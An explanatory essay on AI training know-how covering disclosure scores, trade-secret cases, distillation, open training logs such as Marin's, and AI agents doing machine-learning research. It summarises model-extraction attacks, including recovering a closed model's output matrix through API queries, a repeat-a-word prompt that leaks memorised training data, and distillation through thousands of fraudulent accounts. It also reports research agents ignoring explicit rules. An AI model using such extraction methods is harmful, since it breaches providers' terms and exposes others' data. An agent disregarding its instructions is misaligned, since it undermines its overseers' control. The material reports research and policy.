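According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code and only 4 with open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. Without the code, rivals can't copy a training run exactly. Developers offered 45 of the 95 models through an API, which lets customers send requests to the developer's servers without receiving the model.

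### Scoring companies on disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most detailed record of what companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other American universities have compiled three editions since 2023. The third, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about each one's flagship model. A company gets one point for each question that its disclosures answer well enough.

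Of the 100 questions, 34 are about what went into building the model, 30 are about the model and its release, and 36 are about how people use it and what rules apply. Seven companies wrote their own reports. Wan and colleagues compiled reports for the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent that searched for anything they had missed. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then object or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

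Every question has the same weight, so a company can reach a middling total without revealing much about training. The table shows eight companies' totals and their points in the four categories most related to know-how.

| Company | Total (of 100) | How it got its data (of 12) | What the data contain (of 5) | Compute (of 9) | The model itself (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 12 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
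| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Google | 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Meta | 31 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The category points are calculated from published percentages. Wan and colleagues also print totals of 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but the table uses the totals that match their published average.

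In these four categories, OpenAI and xAI each earned 1 point out of 30, Anthropic 4 and Google 5. DeepSeek and Meta earned 10 each. Anthropic's higher total comes mostly from its usage policies and its disclosures about risk, which are valuable to the public but don't help anyone train a model.

IBM's disclosures show what other companies could publish. IBM said its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million: $4 million for processing data, and $2 million each for hyperparameter searches, the final pretraining run, and post-training with its experiments. Finding good settings therefore cost as much as the final pretraining run. But IBM sells small models to businesses that want assurances about where the data came from, so it gains more from openness than OpenAI would, and it has fewer frontier methods to protect.

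The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition. Most of this fall reflects a change in which companies were scored, rather than companies becoming more secretive. Four of the 13 companies were new to the index and averaged 21.5, while the nine that appeared in both editions fell from an average of 55 to 49. Wan and colleagues also replaced 55 of the questions, kept 9 unchanged, and made several of the others stricter.

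There are better signs that openness has declined. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). AI21 Labs disclosed its model's training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, although its total score on the index was still the third highest.

### Why companies keep quiet

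Of the reasons laboratories withhold information, competition is the easiest to understand. Research is expensive, and companies have little incentive to give the results away. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies also treat their computing resources as a competitive advantage, which would explain why they don't disclose them.

Companies also withhold details of their training data because the people whose work they used might sue, though they are less likely to volunteer this motive. Anthropic settled one copyright case, brought by authors, for $1.5 billion in 2025. The European Union's AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found in March 2026, in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not done so. Hugging Face and the Swiss developers of a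 model called Apertus had both published adequate summaries, so a small team can evidently do the work. Regulators couldn't impose penalties until August 2026, which may have made it easier for companies to wait.

The risk of misuse is a stronger reason to withhold some kinds of information than others. Someone who wants help with a crime can try the released model and gains nothing from knowing its learning rate. Secrecy about methods protects the public mainly from a group that could train its own version without safeguards, and it adds little protection if the main obstacle for such a group is a lack of chips rather than know-how.

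Security is a better reason to withhold details of how a company guards its weights. Yet Anthropic and Google, which cite security when they decline to answer other questions, describe their measures against theft. Wan and colleagues think that disclosing the level of detail they ask for would reduce security little, if at all.

The main objection to secrecy is that outsiders can't check what companies claim. No company in the index adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests it reports scores on, so a high score could partly reflect memorised questions. Only three companies publish evidence that their safety measures work, and none gives outsiders enough to repeat the evaluation. Secrecy also leaves researchers with less to build on. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that DeepMind's rules would do this in many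 industries, and she doubted that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold so readily. Iris.ai makes software for scientists, so it benefits from other people's openness.

Secrecy may also drive staff away. Tom Hurd of Zeki Data, which tracks AI workers, told Nolan that DeepMind's hiring and retention had worsened while it was tightening its publication rules. But 39% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic or OpenAI, which disclose even less about how they train their models. DeepMind staff also mentioned better pay elsewhere and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Some researchers clearly care about publishing, but that doesn't seem to have determined where most of those who left DeepMind went.

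### How much more do insiders know?

Nobody has properly surveyed insiders about what they know. One safety researcher, who works outside the leading companies but talks often to their staff, guesses that access to one company's private information would be about as useful as seeing everything semi-public, including rumours, 2.5 months early. The company staff the researcher asked gave a similar median.

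On this account, insiders' most useful knowledge is about how companies shape a model's character and combine safety training with reinforcement learning, and their knowledge of algorithms and architecture is the least useful. They also see new models early, though competition has shortened the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Some staff say private information moderately changed their view of AI's risks, while others say it made little difference.

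The estimate probably understates what a competitor would gain. It measures how much the information would help someone trying to make AI safer, and a better learning-rate schedule would help little with that but would help a rival a lot. The researcher is also already well informed, so someone at a university without the same contacts would learn more.

Inside knowledge also arrives unevenly. OpenAI had begun the work that led to its reasoning models by November 2023, and it released o1-preview in September 2024. For those ten months, its staff knew about one of the most important changes in the field, while outsiders had only rumours. An average of 2.5 months could therefore reflect long periods with only minor secrets and an occasional major one.

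Employees can run their own experiments on the company's models and chips, or ask the people who ran the previous ones, which even a complete copy of the files would not let an outsider do. But a team that believes it has the secret to some ability may be overconfident and ignore better work done elsewhere.

### Files and skills in trade-secret law

American law distinguishes trade secrets from an employee's general skill and experience, which roughly matches the distinction between secret and tacit knowledge. Information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it and it has value because other people don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. General skill and experience are not trade secrets, even if the employee gained them entirely at the company's expense. A company that sues must describe the secret specifically enough to distinguish it from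 what skilled people in the field already know.

A company can protect a data mix in court more easily than its researchers' sense of which bumps in the training loss are harmless. It can write the data mix down and show who had access to it, but it would struggle to describe a skill that it can't put into words.

Records of failed experiments can be trade secrets, since a rival could save money by not repeating them. But a researcher who changes jobs can't forget what failed, and it would be hard to prove that the researcher avoided an experiment because of something learned at the old company. Since experiments cost so much, knowledge of what failed may be some of the most valuable knowledge that people take with them.

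Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, committed a clear case of trade secret theft. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied Google documents into a notes program on his work laptop, turned them into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The documents described Google's AI chips, the systems built around them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Meanwhile, he was starting his own AI company in China. His lawyers argued that Google had not kept the documents secret, because thousands of its employees could see them. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

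The jury had to decide whether Ding stole the documents, not whether another team could have used them to build a working cluster. The documents covered a part of the job that is relatively easy to specify, and Ding's company would probably still have had a lot to learn about running a large cluster.

xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI was closer to the line. In September 2025 xAI accused OpenAI of hiring its staff in order to get its secrets, and alleged that some of them had copied source code and other confidential files before leaving. OpenAI denied it. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint, with permission to file an amended one, because xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI itself had encouraged the copying or used the material.

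The ruling shows how much a company can legally gain by recruiting. A new employee who brings a former employer's files may be liable, but the new employer generally is not unless it improperly acquired or used the secrets in them. There is usually no case against either if the employee brings only skill. Even a clear win for xAI would have protected its code but left the judgement of the people who wrote it unprotected.

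### What a released model gives away

A company that keeps every document secret still reveals a good deal when it releases a model, including that the result is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the first four-minute mile, after which other runners soon managed it too. It thinks rivals put more effort into copying a breakthrough when they know it can work.

If the developer also releases the weights, outsiders get the full architecture. The files contain the number and size of the layers, and the code needed to run the model specifies how they connect. Rivals can copy a new design, such as DeepSeek's method for saving memory, directly from that code. But the weights don't come with the learning-rate schedule, the order of the data or the designs that the team tried and rejected. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the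 information about training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. More complete releases exist, such as Apertus, for which a Swiss consortium published its data and training code as well as the weights.

Closed models also leak some of their design. To choose the next token, a language model's last layer multiplies a list of d internal numbers by a fixed matrix W and produces a score for every token in its vocabulary:

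scores = W × (internal numbers).

The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but the width of the network, d, is only a few thousand. All the possible lists of scores therefore lie in a space of d dimensions. Someone who collects more than d such lists can find d by calculating how many of them are linearly independent.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did this in 2024 to two of OpenAI's small commercial models, and recovered the whole of W, up to a change of coordinates, for less than $20. The API didn't show every score, so they worked out the missing ones from many queries. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The width is useful to know, but it's a small part of a model's design and doesn't show how the company trained the model.

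A model can reveal its training data too. Liu and colleagues showed that sampling from open models with an empty prompt gives a rough picture of their data mix. In 2023 a team including Milad Nasr and Carlini found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever sometimes made it break off and print text it had memorised. With about $200 of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages from its training data. These proved that particular texts were in the data, but were far too few to reconstruct the full set of trillions of tokens.

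### Learning from another model's answers

A rival can get much more from a model by training on its outputs. In distillation as researchers first defined it, the model being trained, called the student, learns to match all the probabilities that a teacher model gives to possible next tokens. For each token, the training program minimises

−Σ p(v) × log q(v),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, p(v) is the teacher's probability and q(v) the student's. These probabilities tell the student which other tokens would have been nearly as good.

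Customers of a closed model usually see only the text, so the student is trained as if the teacher had given the chosen token a probability of 1 and all others 0. The sum then reduces to −log q(chosen token), the ordinary pretraining loss. This is training on synthetic data and needs no access to the teacher's weights. Epoch AI notes that calling it distillation is inaccurate, though nearly everyone does.

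DeepSeek published the best-known results in January 2025. It had R1 write out solutions to many problems and used about 800,000 examples to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a difficult school mathematics competition (AIME), a broader set of competition problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
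|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student model scored 86% as high as R1 on MATH but only 36% as high on AIME. On GPQA, where guessing among four options gives 25%, it scored 9 points above chance, compared with 46 for R1. The two smallest students started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, so their MATH scores overstate how much they gained from R1.

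The first two rows make the sizes look closer than they are. R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token, while the largest student uses all of its 32 billion. That student has about a twentieth of R1's parameters and scored within 10 points of it on all three tests.

Distillation itself took very little compute. Epoch AI puts the training text at around 4 billion tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, one pass through it with the 32-billion-parameter student takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a five-thousandth of the compute Epoch estimates for R1. Distillation needed so little because the student had already gained its knowledge when Alibaba pretrained it on up to 18 trillion tokens. That pretraining would take about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as R1 itself.

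DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The resulting model scored 47% on AIME and 55% on GPQA, compared with 72.6% and 62.1% for the version trained on R1's outputs. For a developer with a small model, then, training on a stronger model's outputs worked better than repeating that model's training method.

These tests suit distillation unusually well. Epoch AI finds a severalfold saving in pretraining compute on GPQA but a much larger one on MATH, which suggests that such figures depend heavily on the test. To estimate the saving for broader ability, Epoch looks at Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of their training tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. This evidence is thin, but it fits Epoch's guess of a severalfold saving.

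### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from network addresses, account details and patterns in the requests.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | What the requests concentrated on |
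|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Use of software tools, coding and computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

Anthropic said it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

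The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment. DeepSeek had answered a similar suspicion about OpenAI's models in September 2025, in the *Nature* version of its R1 paper. It said it had not deliberately trained its base model on synthetic data, but that the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Critics of Anthropic pointed out that it had trained its own models on other people's writing without asking them.

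Nobody outside Anthropic has checked its counts, and Anthropic has argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so it benefits if Chinese progress looks copied. Still, the claim is specific and commercially plausible. Even if every figure is right, the three cases differ greatly in size. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, or about 7,700 per exchange. Nathan Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. At the same length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to about 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of what DeepSeek used to distil R1 into Qwen. Claude's answers could have improved DeepSeek's models in some areas, but are unlikely to explain most of the models' ability.

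The requests to grade answers may matter more than you would expect from their number. In reinforcement learning, a developer can train a model on its own attempts, using another model's grades as the reward. People who rank answers for post-training often can't explain why one is better, but a model trained on their rankings can reproduce much of their judgement for anyone who sends it a question. Distillation can therefore pass on the results of tacit skill to a developer who has never met the people who have it.

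### What distillation leaves out

A developer that trains on a rival's answers gets examples of good work but doesn't learn how the rival built the model that produced them. Lambert argues that a model needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well in many settings, and Epoch AI agrees that followers will probably still have to build the systems for it. Followers need thousands of tasks with reliable ways to check the answers, software that can generate and score attempts on many chips at once, and people who can tell when a model has found a way to earn rewards without doing the task.

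Copying works worst on long tasks, because the student sees only the situations the teacher got into. Suppose the student goes off course with a small probability ε at each of T steps and can't recover. A mistake at step t spoils the remaining T − t steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is about

εT² / 2.

If ε, the chance of a mistake at each step, is 0.1%, and a mistake spoils every step after it, a 20-step task has about 0.2 spoiled steps, or 1% of the total. A 200-step task has about 20, or 10%. These figures are pessimistic, because real models notice some of their mistakes. Reinforcement learning lets a model practise recovering from its own mistakes, which it can't do by training on a collection of the teacher's successes. Having the teacher grade the student's own attempts also gives the student some of this practice, but the developer then has to run reinforcement learning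 anyway.

Small student models also can't hold all the information in a large one. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on factual recall. Epoch would be surprised if a student a hundredth of its teacher's size could keep the same broad range of abilities.

A follower also depends on the leader continuing to sell access to its models. OpenAI already hides most of the reasoning its models produce, which leaves less to copy. A leader could also keep its best model for its own staff or a few trusted customers. Followers could still train on the outputs of older models, but they would need their own reinforcement learning to surpass those models.

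## Can the know-how be written down or handed to AI agents?

Followers that have to build their own training systems can draw on almost thirty years of published practical advice on training neural networks, much of which is now built into free software. Developers have recently begun handing part of the work to AI agents, which are language models that write and run programs and use the results to choose their next step.

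### From tricks to handbooks

In 1998 Genevieve Orr and Klaus-Robert Müller edited a book called *Neural Networks: Tricks of the Trade*. In the preface, they complained that useful techniques were mostly hidden in people's heads or at the back of conference papers, so newcomers wasted time wondering why their networks trained slowly and performed badly. One chapter recommends shuffling the training examples, shifting the inputs so that they average zero, and choosing smaller starting weights for neurons with more incoming connections. A second edition in 2012 added advice for deep networks. In it, Yoshua Bengio suggested a default learning rate of 0.01 for standard networks, but warned that it would be foolish to rely on the default alone.

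Google's *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (2023) makes much the same complaint as the 1998 preface. It mostly teaches a procedure instead of listing settings. To compare two network designs, for example, the reader first sorts the hyperparameters into those under study, those that need retuning for each design to make the comparison fair, and those that can stay fixed. Someone following this procedure would at least have had to ask whether the fixed warm-up used for OpenAI's 2020 scaling law was fair to small models.

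The guides of 2025 and 2026 cover large clusters and report failures in more detail. Hugging Face's handbook on SmolLM3 has a companion on splitting a model across many chips, based on more than 4,000 test runs. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) gives the reasons for the design of a model with 535 billion parameters, including the evidence for individual components.

### How one trick became a default

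Gradient clipping went from a personal trick to a setting that most people never touch. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that tells the training program which way to move the parameters and how strongly. Its norm is the overall size of the list. Occasionally a strange batch of text produces an enormous gradient, and one oversized step can spoil a long run. Clipping sets a cap, c. Whenever the norm of the gradient g exceeds the cap, the program replaces g with

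g × c / ‖g‖,

which points in the same direction but has norm c.

Around 2012, Tomáš Mikolov was using a version of gradient clipping in his own language models. A 2013 paper he wrote with Razvan Pascanu and Bengio explained why it worked and suggested basing the cap on the gradient's average norm over many updates. Google's playbook is more exact. It recommends starting with a cap that 90% of gradients stay below, and lowering the learning rate instead if more than half end up clipped.

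By then many people used the default cap on gradient size instead of choosing their own. OpenAI used 1.0 for GPT-3, and Megatron-LM and other popular training programs use 1.0 unless the user changes it. The default prevents some accidents, but it doesn't come with the advice to check the size of your own gradients. Some runs need a different cap, and the OPT-175B team had to lower its cap partway through training.

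### What training software leaves to the user

Megatron-LM, the free Nvidia program that several of GPT-3's imitators used, contains default settings as well as the code for splitting matrices and layers between chips, combining the chips' updates and saving checkpoints. In 2020 a developer without this software needed engineers who could write it.

The software also keeps improving. NVIDIA reports that updates alone made the same machines 1.5 times as fast in six months at training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. If NVIDIA's measurement of its own product is right, users got the equivalent of 50% more chips without hiring anyone. Every user got the same updates, so they lowered the skill a newcomer needs without giving any user an edge over the others.

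The user still has to choose the data, the hyperparameters and how far to split the model in each direction, and decide what to do when the loss doesn't fall as expected. Standard methods can also fail on a new design, as the start-up Arcee found when it trained Trinity Large. Trinity is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts (four of 256 in this case).

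According to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*, some of the model's experts stopped receiving tokens in early runs and the model stopped improving. Arcee was balancing the load with an existing method that corrected every imbalance by the same amount, whatever its size. With 256 experts, the corrections kept overshooting and the load never settled. Arcee's engineers wrote a new method that makes corrections in proportion to the imbalance and smooths them over time. Because they were short of time, they introduced it together with five other stabilising changes. The whole run then had no spikes.

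Arcee had first trained two smaller models to check its data, design and software, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). The final run cost about $20 million, roughly half the venture capital the company had raised, so Arcee could hardly afford to test the six changes one by one. Anyone can now copy Arcee's solution, but it is hard to tell which parts are necessary.

### Training in public

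Marin, a laboratory that began in 2024 and later joined the non-profit Open Athena, tries to shorten the delay between learning something and writing it down by publishing its code, data, experiments and mistakes as the work happens. Before a large training run, the staff announce the loss they expect, and anyone can watch the actual loss online.

Marin trained its 32-billion-parameter model in public in 2025. On most days one person kept the run going, according to the Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). The loss kept spiking and recovering. Marin's log of the episode records that when the team posted a graph, some readers said the run was doomed and others said it was probably fine.

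The staff had left the clipping cap at 1.0. They noticed that gradient norms were usually about 0.2 and often rose much higher just before a spike, so they lowered the cap to 0.2 after 56,400 updates. The spikes continued, so they added a second filter on the size of the updates, accidentally switched it off for several thousand steps, and then followed another open laboratory's tip to skip suspicious updates. At 80,000 steps, they could no longer stabilise the run. Rebuilding the optimizer's records helped only briefly, and a different optimizer eventually made the loss climb.

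Marin's retrospective reports that the staff solved the problem by adding QK-Norm to the partly trained network. In a Transformer, each token has a "query" vector that the network multiplies with the "key" vectors of other tokens to decide which of them matter. If these vectors grow too long, the resulting scores become extreme. QK-Norm rescales the queries and keys before they are multiplied. After the change, the loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens and the spikes disappeared.

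Other developers had already recommended QK-Norm in print, but Marin's staff had to judge whether the advice applied to their model. They decided against it because their 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial had both been stable without it. They call that decision hubris. Meta also seems to have trained Llama 3 without QK-Norm, so better hyperparameters might have been enough to keep Marin's training stable. Marin's peak learning rate of 0.0007 was higher than those of all eight published models on Hugging Face's list, although Marin's unusually large batches may justify part of the difference.

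Two more faults appeared near the end. Test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had slipped into the training data in an unusual format, and the model did about 22 points worse than the weakest comparable model when the same questions appeared in the normal format. The program that shuffled the data was also poor. For a dataset of N examples, it filled position x in the training order with example number

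p(x) = (a × x + b) mod N,

where a and b are fixed numbers and "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. Every example appears exactly once, but if a is small, neighbouring positions get neighbouring examples. With a = 3, ten positions in a row usually draw on a stretch of only 28 examples. The team threw away about a trillion tokens of training, cleaned the mathematics data, replaced the shuffle and repeated the last phase. The 1998 book had already told readers to shuffle their examples, but it couldn't tell them that this particular shuffle was bad.

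The later runs went much better. The compute figures below come from the 6 × N × D rule.

| Marin model | Parameters (used per token) | Training tokens | Compute in FLOP | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 8 billion (all) | 12.75 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | Instability late in training, then a fix |
| 32B | 32 billion (all) | 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Beat Olmo 2 32B on 14 of 19 tests |
| 129B | 129 billion (16 billion) | 1 trillion | 1 × 10²³ | Loss within 1% of the forecast, no spikes |
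| Snowball | 67 billion (2 billion) | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ | Loss within 1% of the forecast, no spikes |
| 535B | 535 billion (23 billion) | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Finished pretraining on 5 November 2026 |

Before post-training, Snowball beat Marin's 32B model on the tests used for that model's launch, with about a tenth of the compute. But Marin also grew from one full-time employee to ten in the year to September 2026 (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*), so the improvement isn't due to better documentation alone. Hall also says that scaling laws from an earlier set of Marin models predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2%.

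The 535B run used 768 Nvidia chips, with computing power donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife. Pretraining finished almost four weeks before 1 December, the end date expected in Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The run used roughly eight times GPT-3's compute, but about a twenty-fifth of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5.

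Dial's account of the preparations shows why the run went smoothly. The staff avoided designs that differed much from their two previous runs, even promising ones, because switching would have meant giving up the evidence that the old design was stable. They also used the chips as much as possible in the month before launch and looked through many graphs, hoping to notice problems they hadn't thought to look for. They found a numerical error that occurred in about one step in 10,000, and only in one run in ten. They also found that a setting that looked fine became unstable when they raised the learning rate by 20%.

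Marin now treats some of its old fixes as routine. In the 8B run, the network's scores for possible next tokens drifted out of control late in training, until the staff added a small penalty on large scores, called a z-loss. Dial lists z-loss among the standard components of the 535B model, which also uses a form of QK-Norm. When the staff tried leaving out the z-loss before the 535B run, the loss blew up in long runs.

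Post-training has been harder to do in public. Feuer (2026) writes in *Post-Training in the Open* that open reinforcement learning software is immature compared with what frontier laboratories use, and that very little good reinforcement learning data is public. Other new laboratories buy private datasets and hire large engineering teams. Marin's staff post-trained more than 100 versions of Snowball, and the released one descends from a chain of 14. They estimate that it is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

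### Does the writing catch up?

How much know-how stays unwritten depends on how fast new know-how appears and how long people take to write it down. If n new lessons appear each year and each takes T years on average to reach a handbook or a program, the number still unwritten at any moment settles at about

n × T.

Handbooks and public laboratories reduce T. New chips, larger runs and new training methods increase n, and secrecy increases T for everyone outside the company. So newcomers can get better instructions every year while the leaders still have just as much unpublished knowledge.

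Marin's record suggests that people eventually write down most of what a given task requires. A team of about ten can now train a model with more compute than GPT-3 used and forecast its loss closely, with far less trouble than OPT-175B's similarly small team had. But this is pretraining with a design close to earlier ones, at a scale the leaders passed years ago. Trinity Large and Snowball's post-training were less familiar tasks, and the teams still had to find out a lot for themselves. Work at the frontier probably produces new unwritten knowledge about as fast as people write down the old, though nobody has measured either rate.

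### Agents that can do the engineering

An agent could help with what handbooks leave out, because it can apply general advice to a particular program. It may have read every public guide and bug report, and a team can run many copies at once.

Early tests of AI agents gave mixed results. In 2024 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave agents and human experts seven research engineering problems, with scores calculated automatically. The best agents scored four times as high as the people with two hours per problem, but only half as high with 32 hours. In 2025 OpenAI asked agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code, and graded them on 8,316 small requirements. The best agent met 21% of them. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for doctorates reached 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for the best agent.

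Those models are long out of date. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 agents had beaten expert humans at several tasks with a fixed score, including training a small GPT-2-like model faster. But in research somebody usually has to decide what to measure, and agents can't learn that from a score. Kirgis and colleagues therefore gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results as they would a conference submission. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for chips, and full access to the web.

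The agents did all of the engineering without human help. Both papers were still clear rejections, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas close to the original authors' ideas, then dismissed them after testing them on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated. Within ten hours both had dropped their most ambitious goals. They asked other AI systems for reviews. These reviews found many of the flaws that the human graders later found, and none recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. They finished with hours left and more than half of the model credit unspent.

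Like the Glasgow physicists with their sapphire, the agents could carry out each step but couldn't judge how long to keep trying. Instructions alone didn't fix this, because the agents didn't follow explicit rules about exploration time and paper length.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they might have preferred their own approach. A second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with different software around it, failed in nearly all the same ways, so the weakness wasn't specific to one company's model. Both companies have since released stronger models, so these results may already be too pessimistic.

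### Inside the leading laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic both report that agents already help them a great deal. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the model's 81-page system card, the document describing its abilities and risks, doesn't mention this. Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

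The figure of 12 is hard to take literally. A reader of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, noted that if coding takes half of the working time and the other half can't be shortened, even instant coding only doubles output. In general, if AI does a share f of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − f).

A factor of 12 would require f to be about 92%. People may instead be counting extra work they wouldn't otherwise have done. METR (2026) had already judged in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff gave little evidence because of its sample size and question wording.

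The best outside estimate is much lower. METR had eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that share very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff told METR that the models mostly assisted researchers and did little entirely on their own.

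The estimate of a doubling may be too high, because the index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR also couldn't show readers most of its best evidence, because Anthropic removed it, saying the information could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that publishing the causes of the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. If he is right, this know-how is secret rather than tacit, since rivals could learn a useful part of it from a few published pages.

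Anthropic's researchers also work with models that nobody outside the company can buy. METR's figures include three, whose training ended between July and October 2026. The second was the basis for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on one of Anthropic's system cards. The early version that METR tested was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released, and the third model remained internal. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that the acceleration is hard to see in the public models alone.

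OpenAI has been more open about its internal progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist published a graph of its models' pretraining loss on a private set of text. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models. He acknowledged that publishing this helps competitors see where OpenAI stands. Competitors can't easily compare the numbers with their own, because the loss depends on the test text and on how a developer splits text into tokens. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the graph also includes an unreleased model that is ahead of GPT-6.2.

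### Do agents spread know-how or concentrate it?

Agents may spread know-how because companies sell them. A university group with no engineer who has debugged a cluster can pay for an agent trained on public logs of such work. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment did the engineering for a few thousand dollars each. If a company withdraws its agent, the group can download another. Thinking Machines Lab says its open-weight model can write the scripts for its own further training, according to an article from The Register reposted on SoylentNews. This is the company's own claim, but it concerns a well-documented kind of engineering, which is where agents do best.

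Agents also make public records more useful. Few people will read all of Marin's logs, but an agent can search them in minutes for mistakes that others have already made.

Agents could instead widen the leaders' advantage, because the leaders have better agents and more chips to run them on. A company can also train an internal agent on its own code, its records of failed experiments and its staff's corrections, none of which are in a public handbook. Such an agent could pick up some of the judgement that new employees now learn from colleagues, and the company would keep it when employees leave. Companies have not disclosed how far they have gone with this. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the leaders' advantage from using their own models was perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected it to grow. METR's estimate suggests that it has since become substantial, at least at Anthropic.

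The effect on concentration depends on the difference between the leader's speedup and everyone else's. Suppose a leader progresses at 2 times the old pace and a follower, using the agents on sale, at 1.7 times. The gap between them then grows by about three and a half months of old-pace progress each year. If the follower also reaches 2 times, the gap stays the same. METR studied only Anthropic, so its report can't show whether the gap is growing.

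For now, agents probably help more companies do the ordinary engineering of training runs, while concentrating the less documented work of choosing experiments in fewer companies. Comparing developers' progress since October 2025 would help test this. If companies without strong internal models have sped up as much as Anthropic, the benefits are spreading, although some of that speedup could come from training on the outputs of leading companies' models.

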